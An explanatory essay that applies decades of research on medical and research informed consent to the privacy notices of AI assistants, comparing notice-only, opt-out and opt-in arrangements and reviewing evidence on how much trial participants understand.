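# Informed consent without control: what research on medical consent says about privacy notices from AI assistants

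## What are disclosure, consent and control?

Informed consent is permission that a person gives voluntarily, while able to decide and with adequate information. Surgeons need it before they operate, and researchers usually need it before they enrol someone in a trial. Since the 1970s, researchers have written extensively about what obtaining it requires and how often attempts fail. Users of AI assistants (general-purpose conversational services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) get only a privacy notice about what the company may do with what they type. That often includes sensitive personal data, meaning facts whose exposure can do serious harm, such as those about health, sexuality, addiction or crime.

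### One message, three versions

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they have started drinking again while on medication, and asks what to do. The three versions of this case differ only in the arrangements around the message.

In version A, the company gives the user only a notice that it may store chats, let staff read them and use them to train future models. This is close to ordinary practice for mental-health chatbots. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) describes that practice as a one-time agreement to terms of service, sometimes with a general warning about logging or review.

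Version B has the same notice and adds an opt-out from training, so training goes ahead unless the user objects. In version C, training is opt-in and happens only if the user agrees. Version C also has working deletion, and the company owes the user a duty of confidentiality, roughly a doctor's obligation to keep a patient's affairs private.

| What the company may do | Version A | Version B | Version C |
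|---|---|---|---|
| Train models on the chat | Goes ahead | Goes ahead unless the user objects | Waits until the user agrees |
| Keep the chat | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Ends when the user deletes it |
| Let staff read the chat | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Only within the duty of confidentiality |

People use the word "consent" loosely for being told, understanding, agreeing, being able to refuse, and being able to stop or undo what they agreed to. Here, a person can have some of these without the others.

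Disclosure means giving a person information about what will happen to them or their data. It does not imply that the person understood it or could refuse. The user may have clicked past the notice in spring and typed the message about drinking in autumn. They may have read the line about staff and assumed it applied only to emergencies. Even a careful reader can miss what a company could infer from a chat. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure* argues that people who mention poor sleep or stress at work cannot reasonably expect this to expose their psychiatric history, income or medication. Privacy notices mostly cover what a company collects, stores and shares, and leave out what it could infer.

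Suppose a user understands the whole notice and dislikes it, but needs advice about medication tonight and types anyway. Under US privacy law, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026), merely continuing to use a service can count as the user's choice. Medicine has a similar idea called tacit consent. A patient who does not protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe has consented, because everyone involved understands that holding still means agreeing. But some philosophers, according to *Informed Consent* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think it fraudulent to presume consent from silence where no such convention exists. Continuing to type after seeing a notice looks more like that kind of silence, because the user would probably send the same message whether or not they approved of the company's terms.

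An "I agree" button would show that the user agreed, but not whether they could have refused. A user has an effective choice if they can refuse without unacceptable loss and refusing changes what happens. In version A, the user can refuse only by going elsewhere or by not mentioning their drinking, and leaving that out of a question about medication may lead to a dangerous answer. Someone asking for a soup recipe could walk away and lose almost nothing, so the same notice can give one user a fair choice and another hardly any. Version B gives the user asking about medication an effective choice about training, but none about storage or staff reading the chat.

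Control is the continuing power to decide what happens to one's data, including limiting, stopping or undoing a use. Suppose the version B user finds the opt-out in June, after the company has trained a model on their chats from January. Opting out prevents future uses but doesn't undo that training. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that removing the influence of one person's data from a trained model is technically hard and perhaps impossible at scale, so a person can't withdraw permission as easily as they gave it. Version C avoids most of this problem by asking first, but a user who opts in and changes their mind after training will still have contributed to the model, even if they delete the stored chat.

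Users can also be protected without having read anything. In version C, the default keeps their message out of training either way. The duty of confidentiality binds the company whatever the user has read or clicked, so its protection requires neither consent nor control. Similarly, in medical research, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) says that responsibility for protecting participants always rests with the researchers and never with the participants, "even though they have given consent".

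A disclosure-only safeguard is a notice that gives the person no effective choice about the practice it describes. For the user who has been drinking, version A is entirely disclosure-only, while version B is disclosure-only for storage and staff reading. The label therefore depends on the practice and on the particular person's options, and a single product can have some practices that fit it and others that do not. A disclosure-only notice can still be useful, because regulators and journalists can hold the company to what it published, and some users may keep a name or a diagnosis to themselves after reading it.

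### The elements of valid consent

Writers on research ethics usually divide valid consent into five elements. The list below follows Del Carmen and Joffe's version, which *Challenges in informed consent decision-making in Korean clinical research* adopts.

- Capacity: the person is able to take in the information and reach a decision. Someone who has been drinking may lack it for the evening, and a notice looks the same to them as to anyone else.
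- Disclosure: the person receives the relevant information, which in a trial covers purpose, risks, possible benefits and alternatives.
- Understanding: the person grasps the information and sees how it applies to them. Knowing that "staff may review chats" is some way short of realising that a stranger may read about tonight's drinking.
- Voluntariness: the person decides freely, without coercion or improper pressure.
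- Decision: the person actually settles on yes or no.

Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent* has a longer list of seven elements, which adds a recommendation from the professional and separates the patient's decision from the act of authorising the plan. None of the five elements is a power to stop or undo. The research codes include a right to withdraw, but withdrawing can undo little, since a participant who leaves a drug trial has still taken the drug.

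### Where the requirement came from

Medical consent law first required doctors to get a patient's permission, and only later to inform the patient. *A Modern History of Informed Consent and the Role of Key Information* (Bazzano, Durant and Brantley, 2021) begins with American lawsuits over surgery. In one, decided in 1905, Anna Mohr had agreed to an operation on her right ear, but the surgeon operated on her left ear once she was under anaesthetic. Such cases were treated as battery, which means touching someone without permission. The phrase "informed consent" entered the court record only in 1957, when Martin Salgo sued after a diagnostic procedure left his legs paralysed. Nobody had told him of the risk, and the court held that physicians are liable if they withhold information a patient needs in order to decide. Privacy notices, by contrast, often give people information without asking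 their permission.

Consent in research developed separately. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg ruled on 23 people, 20 of them physicians, accused over medical experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Their verdict included ten rules for experiments on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must have legal capacity, "free power of choice", and enough knowledge and comprehension for "an understanding and enlightened decision". Whoever runs the experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of the consent. A later rule lets the subject end the experiment if continuing seems impossible to them. No country adopted the Code as law, according to *Evolution of informed consent in research*, but it strongly influenced medical ethics.

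The World Medical Association, an international body of physicians, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and has amended it repeatedly, most recently in October 2024. Under the current text, before asking for consent, researchers must make sure that a potential participant has understood the information, and participants may refuse or withdraw "without reprisal". Researchers also need consent to store identifiable data and for any later use they can foresee. If consent is impossible or impracticable to obtain, an ethics committee must approve the later study.

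In the United States the push came from a scandal over a government study that observed untreated syphilis in about 400 poor Black men in Alabama from 1932 to 1972. *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* recounts that the men did not know they were research subjects or that they had syphilis, and that the researchers withheld penicillin after it became available. The public learned of the study in 1972. Two years later Congress created a national commission on research ethics, which published the Belmont Report in 1979. The report's account of consent has three parts: information, comprehension and voluntariness. Under the report, investigators are responsible for finding out whether the subject has understood, and this duty grows with the risk. The commission suggested that an oral or written test might sometimes be suitable.

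US regulations are based largely on that report. In 1991, the federal health department (HHS) and 14 other departments and agencies adopted a shared set of rules, known as the Common Rule. It requires an independent committee, called a review board, to approve most covered studies before they start. The consent section, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), requires researchers to put the key information first and give people a real opportunity to discuss it. Researchers must also tell people that they can refuse or leave without penalty. Consent forms may not include language in which participants appear to give up their legal rights.

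Two of the required items resemble parts of a privacy policy. Researchers must state how far they will keep identifiable records confidential. If they collect identifiable information, they must also state whether they might remove the identifiers and use it in later studies. So a research consent form usually contains a small privacy notice, as part of a process that also includes a conversation, a decision and outside review. According to eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2026), the Common Rule covers only research that federal bodies conduct, support or otherwise regulate. When a company pays for studies of its own users' chats, they will often fall outside the rule.

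### Research and treatment

The Belmont commission distinguished research from practice. Practice aims solely at the well-being of the individual patient and has a reasonable expectation of success, while research tests a hypothesis to produce generalizable knowledge. The two often happen together, as when doctors test a new treatment on patients who need care, and the commission required review of the whole activity if any part of it was research. It also thought that research subjects might want to know more than patients do, since they are in essence volunteers taking on risks that their own care does not require.

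Consent procedures for research are still more demanding than those for equally intrusive treatment, and there is disagreement about whether they should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the usual justification, that research is not meant to benefit the participant, but also notes that independent review makes some studies safer than comparable ordinary care.

Practice and research both have rough counterparts in the case of the drinking user. The assistant's answer resembles practice, because it is meant to help this user now. When the company trains a model on the exchange, the benefit goes to the company and later users, so the user is closer to being a research subject. The same message serves both purposes, though the user came only for the answer.

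### Notice and choice

Privacy law developed separately from medical ethics. The American approach is called "notice and choice". An organisation discloses its data practices, and people then choose by agreeing, objecting or, as above, carrying on. Pistilli and Trevelin trace this approach to a 1973 US government report, whose principles stressed transparency, limits on reusing data without consent, and the ability to correct records. The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the resulting system "privacy self-management" because it gives individuals a set of rights and leaves them to manage their own privacy. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing personal data unless they have one of six legal grounds, as Kochar and colleagues explain. One ground is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and which the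 person can withdraw at any time. A company that relies on another ground still tells people what it does with their data, but doesn't ask their permission.

Research on medical consent may apply to notices from AI assistants, even though many of these notices do not claim to obtain consent. People defend notices on the grounds that users who have been told now know, that users who know and carry on have accepted the terms, and that telling people protects them. Medical researchers have spent decades testing claims of this kind. If a company never asked for permission, evidence that trial participants misunderstand what they sign may be irrelevant, since a notice like the one in version A is no more a failed consent form than a sign about security cameras is. But each of the three claims can still be true or false of a notice, whatever its legal basis. How far the results transfer depends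 on how much a patient considering a trial has in common with someone asking an AI assistant whether it is safe to take their pills.

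## What is consent for, and can a notice alone achieve it?

Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, which is why operating on a patient who agrees is treatment and not battery. Philosophers mostly agree on this but disagree about why a person's permission should matter so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven possible reasons. Two, ownership of oneself and a sense of personal integrity, mainly concern the body. The other five apply more easily to a chat log: protection from harm, autonomy, prevention of abuse, trust, and freedom from other people's arbitrary power. They lead to different conclusions about version A, in which the user who has been drinking gets a notice but no choice about what it describes.

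### Protection from harm

The simplest reason to ask for people's consent is that it helps keep them safe. A researcher may care more about the study than about the participant, and a confident doctor may be wrong. Patients usually know their own interests best and care about them most, so being able to refuse lets them prevent some harms. But they also tend to know less about medicine than physicians do, and they sometimes refuse treatment that would plainly help them. The law allows a Jehovah's Witness to refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, for example, which would be strange if consent were only meant to protect health.

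According to the Stanford entry, the main danger in studies of anonymised health records is a breach of security or confidentiality, and few patients can judge how likely that is. Asking each patient for consent may therefore protect them very little, and better law and engineering would probably protect them more. A company's chat logs raise a similar problem, because the user in version A cannot inspect the servers or find out which staff have access.

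They can withhold information, which works for details that don't affect the answer, such as a surname or an employer. Leaving out the drinking reduces the privacy risk but increases the risk of bad advice about medication, which could easily be worse.

### Authorisation

Since the 1970s, the usual justification for consent has been autonomy, meaning roughly that people should act on plans they have chosen for themselves. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) gave this idea its most influential form. They argue that people use the phrase "informed consent" for two different things.

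One is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without others largely dictating the decision. Someone who authorises an act uses a power of their own to give another person the right to do it, and takes on some of the responsibility. A patient who agrees because the doctor has given an order is, in their comparison, like a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without resisting, but without giving permission either.

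The other kind of consent is consent that satisfies an institution's rules. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a 19-year-old, Carol, who gives a kidney to her twin sister after long discussions with the transplant team. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her state doesn't let people consent to surgery until they are 21, so under the rules she has not consented. The reverse happens when a patient signs a form without reading it and the hospital's rules count that as consent. Health professionals sometimes call this "consenting the patient". On Faden and Beauchamp's account, consent law is mainly about disclosure because courts need something they can readily assess. But autonomous authorisation doesn't strictly require disclosure. A physician having a familiar procedure may already know everything relevant, and so may an engineer who built the company's training system and now asks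 the assistant about pills.

Version A can meet the institutional standard wherever the rules treat continued use as a choice. Whether it involves authorisation depends on the user. Someone who reads the notice, thinks the exchange is fair and types on that basis seems to authorise it, while someone who resents it and types anyway is closer to submitting. The company cannot tell these users apart because it asked neither of them anything. In version C, it asks about training, so it can learn something from a yes.

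Autonomy may not be the whole explanation. The Stanford entry describes a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple factual mistake that no one has time to correct. A decision based on that kind of mistake is not autonomous, yet doctors still may not strap the patient down and operate. So the right to refuse must protect something besides autonomous choice. Similarly, O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, argues that the purpose of consent procedures can't be to protect independence of mind, because they protect timid and conventional choices just as much as independent and reflective ones.

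### Force and deceit

O'Neill thinks a more basic purpose of consent is to provide reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. Patients need a limited amount of accurate information, with an easy way to get more, so that they can check for deceit. They also need an easy way to withdraw consent so that they can check for coercion. A patient with both has "in effect a veto over what is done".

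A company could meet the first condition in version A with a short summary that links to a longer explanation and then to the full policy. It cannot meet the second, because the user has nothing to take back. O'Neill accepts that some decisions, such as having an appendix removed, are irreversible, and that a veto can mean a serious loss, such as going without surgery. But a surgeon has to cut to remove an appendix, while a company can answer a question about medication without later training a model on it. In version A, refusing the training means losing the answer only because the company has tied the two together. Whether that makes an agreement involuntary is a separate dispute.

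The company in version A has not lied to or threatened anyone, so it may have respected the duties that consent is supposed to protect. But O'Neill also requires that people be able to judge for themselves that nobody is deceiving or coercing them.

O'Neill also argues that a person who agrees to something under one description has not agreed to everything it turns out to involve. After a scandal at Alder Hey, a British hospital, some parents said they had agreed to the removal of their children's tissue but not their organs. O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right, even though organs are made of tissue. A user who accepts that chats may "improve our services" may likewise not have accepted that their message about drinking will be used to train a model.

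Pistilli and Trevelin find the same gap in generative AI. A voice actor may let a company use recordings for audiobooks, only to find that a model can now make the same voice endorse a politician. O'Neill does not propose listing more uses, because any act can be described in more detail and patients soon start ticking boxes without thinking. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), O'Neill had already warned that consent may justify even less where new information technologies handle personal data.

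O'Neill and Neil Manson developed these points into a general account in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007), which treats consent as a way of waiving particular obligations that people already have. Everyone is obliged not to cut other people, and a surgical patient waives that obligation for one team and one operation. How demanding the consent procedure should be depends on the obligation being waived, so open-heart surgery calls for a more demanding procedure than taking a pulse. A review of the book, *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), explains that they also reject the idea that information passes from doctor to patient as if through a pipe. Patients doubt what they hear, misunderstand it and draw their own conclusions. With data, Manson and O'Neill care less about the kind of information than about what people do with it. They would care less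 that the message concerns drinking than about who reads it and why.

If the company in version A has no duty to keep the chat private, the user has nothing to waive and the notice is simply an announcement. If the company does have that duty, announcing that it won't comply doesn't remove the duty, just as a surgeon can't get permission to operate by describing the operation. In version C, the company already has a duty of confidentiality, so a user who agrees to training gives it permission that it would otherwise lack.

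### Trust and power

Consent may also matter because it helps preserve trust. If people learned that doctors regularly treated patients without asking, they might ignore medical advice, take themselves off organ donor registers and stay out of trials. The Stanford entry argues that this explanation is incomplete. It implies that secretly drugging a patient is more acceptable if the drug is hard to trace. It also fails to explain why the main victim of forced treatment seems to be the person treated, rather than some future patient who has lost confidence in doctors.

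Other philosophers say that consent honours the trust a patient has already placed in a doctor. This hardly applies to version A, because a company that warns users that staff may read their chats has more or less declined that kind of trust.

More trust isn't always better for the user, though. According to the 2008 review, Manson and O'Neill argue that trust has to be intelligently placed, which requires a workable system of accountability. A blunt notice that staff read chats might make someone trust the assistant less, and if staff do read them, that is an improvement, at least for the people who see the notice. Those people also need some reason to believe the notice, and the company can't supply that by itself.

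The remaining aim of consent is non-domination, which means that nobody should be under another person's arbitrary power. Participants in research depend on investigators who know far more than they do, and the right to leave at any point limits that dependence. In version A, the company alone decides how long to keep the message and who may read it, and it could decide differently next year. The user learns of this power from the notice but gets almost no way to limit it. A notice probably does less for non-domination than for any of the other four aims.

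Outside rules, such as the duty of confidentiality in version C, could do more even if the user never makes a decision. So non-domination can't fully explain consent either. As the Stanford entry points out, doctors supervised too closely to mistreat anyone with impunity still have to ask for consent.

### Does valid consent require understanding?

Many users will not have read the notice, or will have read it without taking it in. Philosophers have argued about the medical version of this problem since the early 2000s. The argument begins from what critics call the standard view, on which researchers must disclose certain facts because consent is valid only if the participant understands them. Together with two other claims, this leads somewhere uncomfortable:

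1. Consent to research is valid only if the participant understands the facts that researchers must disclose.
2. Many participants do not understand those facts, as studies have repeatedly found.
3. It is seriously wrong to do research on competent adults without their valid consent.
4. So a great deal of ordinary medical research is seriously wrong and should stop.

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion. *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) describes a panel of experts who had agreed on what people must understand before joining biobank research, which uses stored samples and data. The experts then learned that a third of potential participants still did not understand all of it after going over it again. For several items, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had failed to understand. Critics have disputed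 the first claim because the second is well supported and the third is hard to give up.

Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, argues that the standard view confuses an aspiration with a minimum standard. Researchers should explain things well and hope to succeed, but a participant who fails to understand may still have consented. The standard view also makes researchers wholly responsible for something that depends partly on the participant. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, sets out the steps of Sreenivasan's main argument:

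- Understanding matters because it lets people protect their own interests.
- In some trials an independent committee has already established that the expected benefit to the participant outweighs the risk.
- People who join such a trial therefore have their interests protected even if they have misjudged the risks.
- So their consent is valid, provided that they are competent, have had a proper explanation and join voluntarily.

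Bromwich replies that hardly any trials are of this kind. Even a comparison of two standard treatments usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies, which carry some risk and don't benefit the participant. A few studies add no procedures and only record how patients do. But participants in these studies who think their care is meant for their own good are right, so they don't have the misunderstanding that Sreenivasan wanted to excuse.

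Bromwich also rejects Sreenivasan's suggestion that consent given out of ignorance should be treated the same way as refusal out of ignorance. Someone who refuses out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has intruded on them, whereas someone who consents gives up a right. The same difference applies to data. If a user turns off training because they wrongly believe the company publishes its training data, the company should still leave their chats out of training.

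Sreenivasan's argument does not support version A in any case, because no committee has compared the risks to the user with the benefits, and the benefits of training go mostly to other people.

Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, look instead at how the two parties treat each other. They argue that the autonomous authorisation test takes too little account of a study's risk and excludes people who only partly understand it, even when joining would suit them and probably do them no harm. They also argue that the test leaves researchers unsure when consent is valid and puts no reasonable limit on the effort they must make to obtain it. Under the fair transaction model, consent can be valid if the researchers have treated the person fairly, even if the person hasn't understood everything. This is plausible for a patient who gets a simple explanation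 and doesn't bother to listen, since it is hard to see what the doctor did wrong.

Millum and Bromwich reach a similar conclusion by comparing two conversations about a drug trial. In one, the researcher knows of risks A and B, explains both and adds that there may be others. In the other, the researcher also knows of risk C but keeps quiet about it. The participant understands the same things in both conversations, so understanding can't explain why the consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second. Millum and Bromwich think the difference is that the second researcher steered the decision by hiding something. On their view, researchers must disclose a fact if they know it, have reason to think it relevant and judge that the participant would reasonably expect to hear it.

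What the participant must actually understand is much less:

- that someone is asking for their consent
- how to give or refuse it
- what they would be agreeing to

Millum and Bromwich argued in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018) that this requirement comes from the conditions for successful communication. If a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient mishears this as a question about traffic, the patient's "yes" doesn't permit anything. The requirement doesn't include understanding the risks or the purpose, because people can agree to an act without knowing them, as they do when they lend a friend the car without asking why.

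Beauchamp, in the commentary published by Bioethics Today, still takes autonomous authorisation to be the basic meaning of informed consent. Ignorance also seems to matter in some cases where nobody has hidden anything. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, discusses an example from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis. Courtney is unwilling to store anything that used to belong to a dictator, and the skis were once Stalin's. If Candace hides this, Courtney's agreement looks defective. If neither of them knows, Candace is blameless, but Courtney's state of mind is the same, and Dougherty thinks that whether Courtney consents depends on facts about Courtney. Taylor concludes that ignorance and false beliefs can undermine consent, though they leave autonomy intact.

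The skis and the drug trial appear to support opposite conclusions, but the researcher warned the trial participant about unknown risks, and the participant accepted them, whereas Courtney assumed that the skis were ordinary. The philosophers Arnon Keren and Ori Lev have built a theory around this difference. According to the Stanford entry, they hold that consent can remain valid if people know that they understand little and withhold judgement accordingly, but that false beliefs are more damaging. A user of an AI assistant who thinks "I have no idea what happens to this" resembles the trial participant, and one who assumes that the chat is as private as a doctor's office resembles Courtney. On Keren and Lev's view, then, an unread notice does the most damage to consent when the user has assumed something false.

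Keren and Lev also consider a doctor who gives an excellent explanation, one that has worked for similar patients, and then discovers that this patient has misunderstood a crucial risk. Intuitively, the doctor should at least try to explain it again. But the doctor has already avoided deceit by explaining the risk well, and nobody has treated the patient unfairly. If consent were only about avoiding those wrongs, the doctor would have no reason to explain further.

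Defenders of the weaker requirements answer that researchers have a duty to help people decide well, which is separate from the requirements for valid consent and becomes more demanding as the stakes rise. Millum and Bromwich describe Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains an early trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. They accept that Billy's consent might be valid and that it might still be wrong to enrol him. This answer seems reasonable, but it makes valid consent less significant than it sounded, since a researcher can have it and still be wrong to go ahead.

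A duty to explain again could apply quite directly to AI assistants. Users sometimes type their misunderstanding into the chat, whereas the publisher of a printed form can't tell when a reader has misunderstood it. If a user writes that they can only say something because nobody else will ever see it, the company has the kind of evidence that would lead a conscientious doctor to stop and correct a patient.

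### An unread notice in versions A and B

Suppose the user has not read the notice. In version B, the weaker requirements may still allow the company to train on the chat, because it described the practice and provided a way to refuse. If the description was clear and the setting easy to find, the company has a fair case under Miller and Wertheimer's model for treating a user who leaves training on as having accepted it. Millum and Bromwich's requirements are harder to satisfy. The user has to know that the company is asking and that doing nothing counts as an answer, and someone who has never seen the setting knows neither. A plain sentence at sign-up might be enough to fix this.

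They would also object to some notices. Researchers who knowingly keep using methods that fail to inform people, when better ones are available, risk steering people's decisions in the way that makes consent invalid. They complain that medical consent forms now resemble website terms and conditions, which people accept with little attention. A company that relies on an easy opt-out but buries it in such a document would be open to the same criticism.

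Relaxing the comprehension requirement changes very little for version A. Nobody asks the user for permission, and the user cannot refuse storage or staff reading and still get an answer. Both would be true even if the user had memorised the notice.

The company could reply that users can refuse by leaving, which is reasonable for someone who wants a soup recipe but not for someone who needs advice about medication. So even under the weaker requirements, an unread notice can be enough for consent only when people could reasonably have refused. More users could do so in version B, but only with regard to training.

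### The case for telling people anyway

There are good reasons to tell people about a practice even if they have no say in it. One comes from a problem with long consent forms. If researchers list every serious risk, the form may become so long that participants understand less of it. If understanding were the only aim, researchers should leave some serious risks out. Most people would find that objectionable, and the Stanford entry suggests that disclosure may also serve other aims, such as transparency and accountability. According to the entry, Manson and O'Neill go further and argue that disclosure can restore trust and deter abuse without patients receiving or understanding every detail, as long as they can easily get the information if they come to suspect abuse.

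A notice can serve this purpose even when hardly anyone reads it, because one careful reader may be enough to help millions of users who never open it. Suppose the company in version A states that it deletes chats after 30 days. A former employee who knows it keeps them for years can show that the statement is false. A journalist can publish the discrepancy, and a regulator can ask the company to explain it. Without the statement, the employee could show only that the company keeps chats for a long time, and the company could say it had never promised otherwise.

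Leaving out information can also mislead people. Millum and Bromwich give the example of a lumbar puncture, after which up to a third of patients get a headache that can be severe. People expect clinicians to mention common risks, so a doctor who leaves this one out implies that it does not exist. Users who expect an intimate conversation to be private could similarly take a company's silence to mean that staff don't read chats. A prominent notice prevents that deception whether or not users also get a choice.

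Some users will act on what they read in a privacy notice, for example by asking a pharmacist or picking a different service. It would be odd to keep the information from them because others can't use it.

How much accountability a notice provides depends heavily on its wording, so the accountability argument gives little support to vague notices and much more to specific ones. The notice in version A lists things that the company "may" do, so the company complies with it whether or not it stores the chat. An outsider could catch the company only if it did something it had left off the list, such as selling the chats to an insurer. A promise to delete chats after 30 days, or to let only a named team read them for a stated purpose, gives outsiders much more to check.

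However well a notice is worded, a company can do exactly what it announced and still be doing something it shouldn't. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, think that medicine is already making the mistake of treating disclosure as a justification for using AI. Clinics put more and more into "front-door consent", the forms that patients must sign before they receive any care. Patients rarely read or understand these forms, and their only alternative to signing is to go elsewhere. Adding a paragraph about AI gives them no decision to make, but it may make a doubtful tool look acceptable because patients have signed something that mentions it.

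Spector-Bagdady and London contrast a mental health chatbot that screens for depression before a therapy appointment, which a patient can decide whether to talk to, with an automated sepsis warning built into the hospital's records, which patients and clinicians usually can't opt out of. The hospital has to show that both tools are safe, effective and fair before it makes sense to ask which of them patients should decide about individually. Spector-Bagdady and London also consider the view that a physician's legal duty to disclose AI is probably greatest when there is no good reason to think that its recommendation is correct. They agree that a reasonable patient would want to know, but argue that asking for consent doesn't make it right to use a tool that the physician has credible reason to believe is faulty.

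For staff reading in version A, this means first asking whether the practice itself is justified. The company might need people to read a sample of chats to find dangerous medical advice. If so, it should be able to explain why it needs identifiable chats, how many people see them and what happens to a reader who gossips. A good answer would justify the practice even to a user who had never seen the notice, and the notice doesn't make up for the lack of one.

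The charge is convincing, but disclosure is still necessary because nobody, including regulators and critics, can judge a practice on its merits without knowing that it exists. The mistake is to treat the notice as if it settled whether the practice is acceptable. That mistake is easy to make where the law can count continued use of a service as the user's choice. In Faden and Beauchamp's account, people who authorise something take on part of the responsibility for it. If a company treats the notice in version A as consent, the user takes on that responsibility without having authorised anything.

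## How much do research participants understand?

Most people who join clinical trials understand most of the main facts about them, but on every point that researchers have tested, a sizeable minority do not. In *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) pooled 103 studies published up to October 2013. The studies covered 135 groups of 8 to 1,789 people and mostly used questionnaires or interviews. The researchers excluded studies designed to improve consent, so their figures describe ordinary practice.

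| What participants had to understand | Share who did | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| Nature of the study (that it is research) | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Voluntary participation | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
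| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
| Alternative treatment after withdrawing | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| That the trial compares treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

Some of these figures probably overstate how much participants understood. Two thirds understood the risks, for example, but only 54.9% could name one. Confidentiality is the item closest to a privacy notice, but Tam and colleagues defined it as knowing that the researchers will not reveal personal information, which someone might assume without reading the form. The user in version A has to learn that staff may read the chat, which is less comfortable, and the 66.2% figure is weak evidence of how many users would take that in.

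Understanding did not improve on any item over 30 years. Tam and colleagues offer four possible explanations: participants may already understand as much as they ever will, trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect a gain. The first seems least likely, because some experiments with better forms and longer conversations have raised scores substantially.

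Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, draw the bleaker conclusion from 14 questionnaire studies that only a small minority of patients understood randomisation, risks or side effects. Their table doesn't really support this. Correct answers about randomisation ranged from 10% in an Argentine study of rheumatology patients to 96% in one group of candidates for an HIV vaccine trial. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali, only 7% understood the side effects, while in a trial in Botswana about 90% understood the risks. Even within the Malian study, 85% of urban participants knew that taking part was voluntary, compared with 21% of rural ones. Results vary so much that an average is a poor guide to any particular trial.

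A newer meta-analysis, published in *PLOS One* in 2024, is not safe to use. The journal's editors retracted it because of concerns about possible manipulation of the publication process (*Retraction*, 2025), but researchers still cite it.

Results from recent individual studies vary as widely as those from the older ones. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* describes a malnutrition survey in western Ethiopia in which 26.3% of participants knew they were taking part in research and 27% knew they could withdraw. *Understanding Informed Consent* reports that people in Romania who read a standard consent scenario gave an average of 6.81 correct answers out of 8.

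### How many people understand all of it?

A participant who knows they can leave a trial but knows nothing about its risks has understood only part of what they agreed to. It would therefore be useful to know how many participants understand several parts at once, but Tam and colleagues' figures narrow this down less than one might expect.

According to pooled figures, 74.7% of participants know that they are taking part in research, 67.0% understand the risks, 66.2% understand confidentiality and 75.8% know that they can withdraw.

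- At most 662 people, or 66.2%, can understand all four. This happens if everyone who understands confidentiality also understands the other three.
- The smallest possible number is zero. There are 253 people who miss the nature of the study, 330 who miss the risks, 338 who miss confidentiality and 242 who miss the right to withdraw. That makes 1,163 gaps, which is enough for each of the 1,000 people to have at least one.
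- If understanding one item had no bearing on understanding another, the share would be 0.747 × 0.670 × 0.662 × 0.758, or about 25%.

The pooled data can't show which of these is closest, because they give the share of participants who understood each item, not how each person answered across items. The percentages also don't all describe the same people. For example, researchers measured understanding of withdrawal in 79 data sets but understanding of placebos in only 15. Finding the joint figure would require individual answers from studies that asked about all four.

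The true share is probably above 25%, since the same people tend to have several gaps in understanding, but it could still be well under half. In Tam and colleagues' analysis, participants with less education were less likely to understand both the nature of the study and their right to withdraw, and critically ill patients were less likely to understand both the nature of the study and confidentiality.

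Participants are not good judges of how much they understand. In the Argentine study, 51.4% of the 105 patients rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when the researchers tested them. Most said they had read the whole form. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska point out that patients who don't know they have misunderstood something have no reason to ask about it.

### Therapeutic misconception

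A participant can get many of these items right and still misunderstand what the trial is for. In 1982, Paul Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed psychiatric patients who had joined clinical trials and reported what they called therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that researchers designed the study around the participant's own treatment. The trials assigned treatments at random, used placebos and kept both patients and doctors from knowing which treatment each patient received. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* reports that many of the patients still thought they had received the medication that was best for them.

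Mistaking a trial for ordinary treatment is serious because research can compromise care. A doctor who sees that a dose isn't working can change it, whereas a trial may require everyone to stay on the same dose. Someone who makes this mistake has no reason to weigh that drawback.

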